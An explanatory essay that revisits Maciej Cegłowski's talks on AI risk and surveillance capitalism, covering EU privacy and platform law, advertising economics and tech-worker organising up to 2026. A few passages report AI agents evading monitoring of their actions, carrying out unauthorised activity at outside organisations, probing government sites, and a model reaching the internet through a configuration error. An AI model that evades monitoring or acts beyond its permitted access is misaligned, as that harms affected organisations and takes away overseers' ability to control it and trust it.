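*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in citing these experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The participants saw a few headlines once and answered straight away, and they could give every danger a high score. Newspapers and parliaments have limited space and time, so they can't give every danger a lot of attention. Sinha (2026) complained in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" public and policy discussion of AI in September 2026, as they seem to at least once a year.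 But one of the triggers that month was the attack on Hugging Face, which had already harmed the company.

Governments have also dealt with both kinds of danger at once. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, a few months after hundreds of researchers and executives signed a warning about extinction. The order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests and directed agencies to act against discrimination by algorithms in housing and hiring. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

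Warnings about extinction may be too weak to distract many people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such warnings have not led to lasting public campaigns. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found more concern when the messages dealt with everyday subjects, such as jobs, relationships or mental health.

No experiment has tested Cegłowski's version of the claim, which is about the industry's talent. But his talk also offers a simpler explanation, that the companies neglected present harms because surveillance "earns them a fortune". A company with no interest in Mars or superintelligence would have the same reason to keep tracking people.

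### Are the worriers avoiding messy problems?

Cegłowski said that tech culture prefers hard, abstract problems to ones that have been "sullied by contact with reality". In 2017 this was a reasonable description of some research on AI risk. MIRI worked largely on mathematical theory, sometimes by asking what a program could do with unlimited computing power. In its reply to Cegłowski, it admitted that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI was "a huge problem". It answered the charge that concern about AI risk was religious by saying that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and that only arguments and results can tell them apart, though the field had many arguments and few results at the time.

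Work on future AI and work on present harms have become much harder to separate since the talk. Reuters reported that two groups of safety evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had searched OpenAI's internal systems for weaknesses and found one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI has also had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. This is ordinary security work on products that people already use, so anyone who wants limits on what the talk called "pedestrian AI" now has to deal with the same companies, and often the same models, as the safety evaluators.

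If engineers are as careless as Cegłowski argues, that is also a reason to worry more about powerful AI. A configuration error, for example, let OpenAI's model onto the internet. Cegłowski said in 2016 that people who cannot build a secure webcam have no hope of programming ethics into a superintelligence. MIRI agreed that nobody should try, and said that researchers should look for designs that tolerate mistakes.

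His suspicion of the leaders' motives has held up better. Altman wrote in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and by the end of the year he had helped found OpenAI to build it. O'Sullivan (2025) argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that tech leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Cegłowski had also warned that believers in superintelligence would want everyone's data. MIRI saw no connection between the belief and the desire for data, and logically there is none, but in practice OpenAI trained its models on vast amounts of web text without asking most of the people who wrote it.

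### OpenAI's power

OpenAI's growth is evidence against the charge of fantasy, because customers pay for products that work. In October 2025 a sale of employees' shares valued the company at $500 billion. Its growth also supports Cegłowski's larger complaint that tech companies answer only to themselves. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit, which had a duty to humanity rather than to investors, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days.

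Musk's rockets have led to a similar problem. Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by his company SpaceX, and in 2022 he refused a Ukrainian request to switch it on near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Cegłowski kept criticising plans to send people to Mars, notably in his essay *Why Not Mars* (2023), but the power Musk gained from his rockets has mattered before anyone has reached Mars.

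For now, AI companies largely decide for themselves when to stop. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for a slowdown, but Trump said in September 2026 that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found in its production safeguards, but neither group has verified the fixes.

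Employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits before safety. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. Some people at the companies would rather keep the most powerful models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse, but it would leave a few companies with tools that nobody else has and few outsiders could examine.

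## Whether European law and tech workers can restrain the companies

By the end of the Berlin talk, Cegłowski had given up on the American government, and he thought American tech workers had the power to change their companies "but not the desire". He asked Europe to pass four laws and to organise a union at every major tech company. EU law now contains a weaker version of each, but unions have made much less progress.

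### Four rules

Cegłowski wanted the EU to:

- limit the storage of behavioural data to 30 days
- let people refuse data collection and keep using the service
- ban the sale or transfer of behavioural data, including to advertising networks
- require advertisers to match advertisements to content, never to users.

He expected Google and Facebook to survive these rules and still make some money, publishers to recover part of their lost advertising revenue, and covert political campaigns to lose their main tool. He also hoped the benefits would spread beyond Europe. When European regulators made Facebook delete accounts permanently, he said, the way the company organised its data forced it to do the same for users everywhere.

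That precedent was a poor guide. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect in May 2018. In his 2019 Senate testimony, also published on Idle Words, Cegłowski said that Google and Facebook had moved 1.5 billion non-European users' records out of the EU's jurisdiction.

### How long companies may keep data

Under the GDPR, companies may keep personal data only for as long as they need it for a stated purpose. The law sets no fixed period, so a company can argue that it needs years of records to personalise advertisements. In October 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that Meta could not use all its data about a person for advertising without a time limit, but the court did not set one.

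Cegłowski's 30-day limit would help most in a breach. If a service has recorded someone every day for ten years, a thief who breaks in once gets 3,650 days of records without the limit and 30 with it. If the thief stays hidden for another 180 days and copies each new day's records, the totals are 3,830 and 210. The longer intrusion makes the theft seven times larger under the limit, but the thief still gets only about 5.5% of what they would get without it.

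Thirty days of location data can still reveal where someone lives, works and worships. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four approximate times and places were enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of 1.5 million phone users.

A rule requiring companies to delete old data might not hurt them much. In his Philadelphia talk, published on Idle Words, Cegłowski said that Facebook's targeting favours recent behaviour anyway. But if old data adds little to targeting, deleting it won't weaken targeting much.

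His 2019 testimony points to a larger gap. A company can delete the data it used to train a machine-learning model and keep using the model, so under a 30-day rule it could train on each month's records before deleting them. Cegłowski also told the senators that nobody could run a model backwards to recover its training data, which turned out to be wrong for language models. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported that they had extracted more than 600 passages of training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including some people's contact details.

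A retention limit would therefore have to cover models as well as databases. American regulators have already made companies delete models in individual cases. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent.

### Refusing to be tracked

The right to refuse tracking has come closest to becoming law, through a dispute with Meta. In January 2023 Ireland's data regulator rejected Meta's claim that behavioural advertising was part of its contract with users. That July, the EU's highest court rejected the company's next justification, a "legitimate interest" in showing such advertisements. But the court said Meta could offer users who refused tracking an equivalent service "if necessary for an appropriate fee". In November 2023 Meta told Europeans to accept tracking or pay at least €9.99 a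 month.

The Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law for the largest platforms, is stricter. It requires them to get consent before combining personal data between services, and to give people who refuse a less personalised but equivalent alternative, as SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025) explains. The European Commission found that Meta's offer broke this rule and fined the company €200 million, as Munch (2025) reported in *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*. Meta earns that much in about half a day. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, doubted in *Commission slams Apple and Meta for breaching the Digital Markets Act* (2025) that such low fines would change the companies' behaviour.

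The threat of further penalties seems to have had more effect. Meta had added a less personalised ad option in November 2024, but the consumer organisation BEUC (2026) objected that it appeared late in the process and that Meta described it unclearly. Since January 2026 users have been able to choose between seeing fully personalised ads and sharing less data to see less personalised ones. The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) describes this as the first such choice on Meta's social networks.

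People can share less data, but they still do not have the right Cegłowski wanted, which is to refuse collection altogether. The law also covers only the largest platforms. In July 2025, Meta asked an EU court to annul the decision or reduce the fine, according to *Meta's €200M DMA fine over 'pay or consent'* (Gupta, 2025).

### Selling data and targeting advertisements

The EU does not ban the sale of behavioural data. Companies need a legal ground to pass it on, usually consent, which they collect in bulk. At the Senate hearing, Cegłowski described a weather site that asked European visitors to agree to 119 services and trackers. He had also spent an hour reading the privacy policies behind Tumblr, a blogging site with 201 advertising partners, and still couldn't tell what it tracked. In 2024 journalists from the German outlets netzpolitik.org and Bayerischer Rundfunk obtained a free sample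 of 3.6 billion phone locations in Germany from a data broker.

The limits on targeted advertising are more specific. Peter Chase of the German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute, pointed out in the Senate Banking Committee's *Privacy Rights and Data Collection in a Digital Economy* (2021) that Europeans have an absolute right to object to profiling for direct marketing. But they have to know about it and use it. The Digital Services Act, another 2022 law, stops online platforms from profiling children for advertising, and from using sensitive data such as religion, health or politics to target ads at anyone. Platforms can still target adults based on most of their other behaviour.

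A separate regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. Campaigns may target people online only with data collected from those people, and only if they explicitly consent to its use for political advertising. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU. Ending sales went further than Cegłowski had asked, since he would have allowed political advertisements matched to the content around them. But politicians' ordinary posts still spread through ranked feeds, and new parties have lost a cheap way to reach voters.

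### The Digital Omnibus

The EU is considering loosening some of its rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's privacy, data and AI laws that it said would save €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems called the package "a gift to U.S. Big Tech", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A technology trade group complained that the changes were not bold enough.

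Under the Commission's original proposal, some data might not have counted as personal even if somebody could use it to identify an individual. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that national governments' negotiating position, agreed in October 2026, keeps the existing definition. But the governments would let websites use some cookies without consent, for example to measure audiences, and would make it easier to train AI on personal data, including some sensitive data. The AI change would widen the gap in Cegłowski's retention rule, because a trained model can remain in use after the data is deleted.

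The privacy changes are not yet law. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the governments gave final approval to a separate set of amendments, to the EU's AI Act, in June 2026. But negotiations on the privacy rules have to wait until the European Parliament agrees its position. In its *Ranking*, Schrems's organisation noyb counted more than 1,000 amendments from members of the Parliament.

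Cegłowski chose Europe because he believed it had the "clout" and "independence" to regulate American companies. Meta's concessions show that it has some clout, but its independence is less certain. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. That December his administration barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States.

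### The cost of privacy rules

Privacy rules can strengthen the companies they are meant to restrain, because large companies can afford more lawyers and engineers. In his 2019 testimony, Cegłowski acknowledged that the GDPR had "significantly strengthened Facebook and Google" at the expense of smaller companies that track people. When a senator asked whether the law was giving people control over their data, he said it was too soon to tell.

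Garrett Johnson and colleagues studied more than 27,000 websites and found that, just after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15% fewer outside technology companies. Concentration among those companies rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining relative to others. Both changes had disappeared by the end of 2018. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found a more lasting loss in the Google Play store, where about a third of apps left and the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have handled people's data carelessly, but others were probably useful.

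These findings are stronger evidence against relying on consent than against Cegłowski's rules. People are more likely to agree to tracking by a company they use every day than by an advertising network they have never heard of. A ban on user targeting would remove the familiar companies' advantage. It would hurt Facebook more than Google, though, because Google can match a search advertisement to the words someone has just typed.

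Cegłowski's example among publishers was the New York Times, which stopped using advertising networks in Europe and sold its advertisements there directly. Its advertising revenue rose and stayed higher into 2019. NPO, the Dutch public broadcaster, switched to contextual advertising and reported online advertising revenue more than 60% higher in January 2020 than a year earlier. Both are well-known organisations that can sell space directly, which a small website may not be able to do.

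Larger studies have produced conflicting estimates. In 2019 Google disabled tracking cookies for some visitors to 500 large publishers and reported that revenue from those visitors fell by 52% on average. The same year, Veronica Marotta and colleagues examined millions of advertisement sales by an American media company and found that a cookie raised the company's revenue by only about 4%. Google has an interest in the higher figure. Advertisers in its experiment could also spend their money on tracked visitors instead, which a general ban would prevent. The loss under Cegłowski's rule would probably be smaller than 52%, but no government has tried the rule.

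Meta, at least, could absorb a large loss. It estimated that Apple's 2021 rule requiring apps to ask iPhone users for permission to track them would cost the company about $10 billion in 2022. Its revenue that year was still $117 billion.

### Why Cegłowski turned to workers

Cegłowski looked to tech workers to put pressure on the companies after ruling out boycotts, shareholders and the press. In Philadelphia he added that advertisers and publishers could win limited changes but would not help abolish the system they relied on.

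Employees had more power because they were scarce, expensive to hire and slow to train. Cegłowski thought that a few dozen people on an operations team, which keeps a company's systems running, could shut down Google if they acted together. But ruling out other ways to restrain the companies doesn't show that employees will succeed. They would have to risk well-paid jobs together, and Cegłowski called American tech workers "passive and fatalistic".

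Cegłowski hoped European unions would make collective action easier, and that their example would help organisers in America. He wanted unions to bargain over products as well as pay. They could demand disappearing group messages on Facebook, a "travel mode" for social media, and a barrier between people's Gmail and Google's advertising data. They could also insist on human oversight of algorithms and refuse to cooperate with Trump.

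### The record since 2018

Workers won their clearest victories in 2018, a year after the pledge and walkout over Trump's immigration policies. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. On 1 November about 20,000 employees walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment, including a $90 million exit package for an accused executive. A week later Google stopped forcing employees to take harassment claims to private arbitration.

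Later campaigns at Google achieved less. Two of the walkout's organisers left in 2019 after accusing the company of retaliation, which it denied. Employees founded the Alphabet Workers Union in 2021, but only about 1% of the workforce has joined, and the union cannot bargain for most employees. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after protests against Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

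Tech workers had also become easier to replace. Google's parent company announced 12,000 job cuts in January 2023, and Meta announced 21,000 in two rounds between November 2022 and March 2023.

Pressure from workers was more effective when combined with press coverage. By August 2025, Microsoft employees had been protesting against the company's work for Israel for more than a year, and it had dismissed several of them. That month, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. In September, Microsoft cut off the unit's access to some services.

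Employees of AI companies have shown their power, though not always in the way Cegłowski hoped. In 2023 OpenAI's staff forced the board to reinstate Sam Altman. In spring 2025 about 300 Google DeepMind employees in London sought to join a union, partly because of military contracts. In February 2026 hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI still reached an agreement with the Pentagon and, after criticism, added wording against domestic surveillance.

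European unions have mostly fought over jobs and working conditions. In July 2025, TikTok moderators in Berlin went on strike over plans to replace about 150 people with AI and outside contractors. Their union, ver.di, wanted severance pay and longer notice periods rather than a say in how TikTok ranks videos. German works councils, which employees elect, have a legal say over software that monitors staff, but no similar say over the products a company sells.

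European workers also rely on privacy law. Uber drivers have used the GDPR to get their data from the company and defend their rights at work, according to *Digitaler Omnibus*, on netzpolitik.org. A European Trade Union Institute study, also covered on the site, concluded that the Commission's proposed changes would weaken employees' data rights.

### When AI writes the code

Cegłowski expected programmers' power to be temporary. In Philadelphia he predicted that companies would soon be able to use machine learning without "skilled artisans". Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

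AI weakens tech workers' threat to stop writing code, since a few managers and strikebreakers could use it to do much of the work. But Anthropic's engineers still direct the models and review the results. Each is now responsible for much more code, so losing a few at once could do more damage than it would have in 2017.

Cegłowski's strongest example also concerned the people who keep systems running. No matter who writes the code, a small operations team can still threaten a company as long as management needs people to run its systems and fix them when they fail. The team would lose most of that power if management trusted AI to do both.
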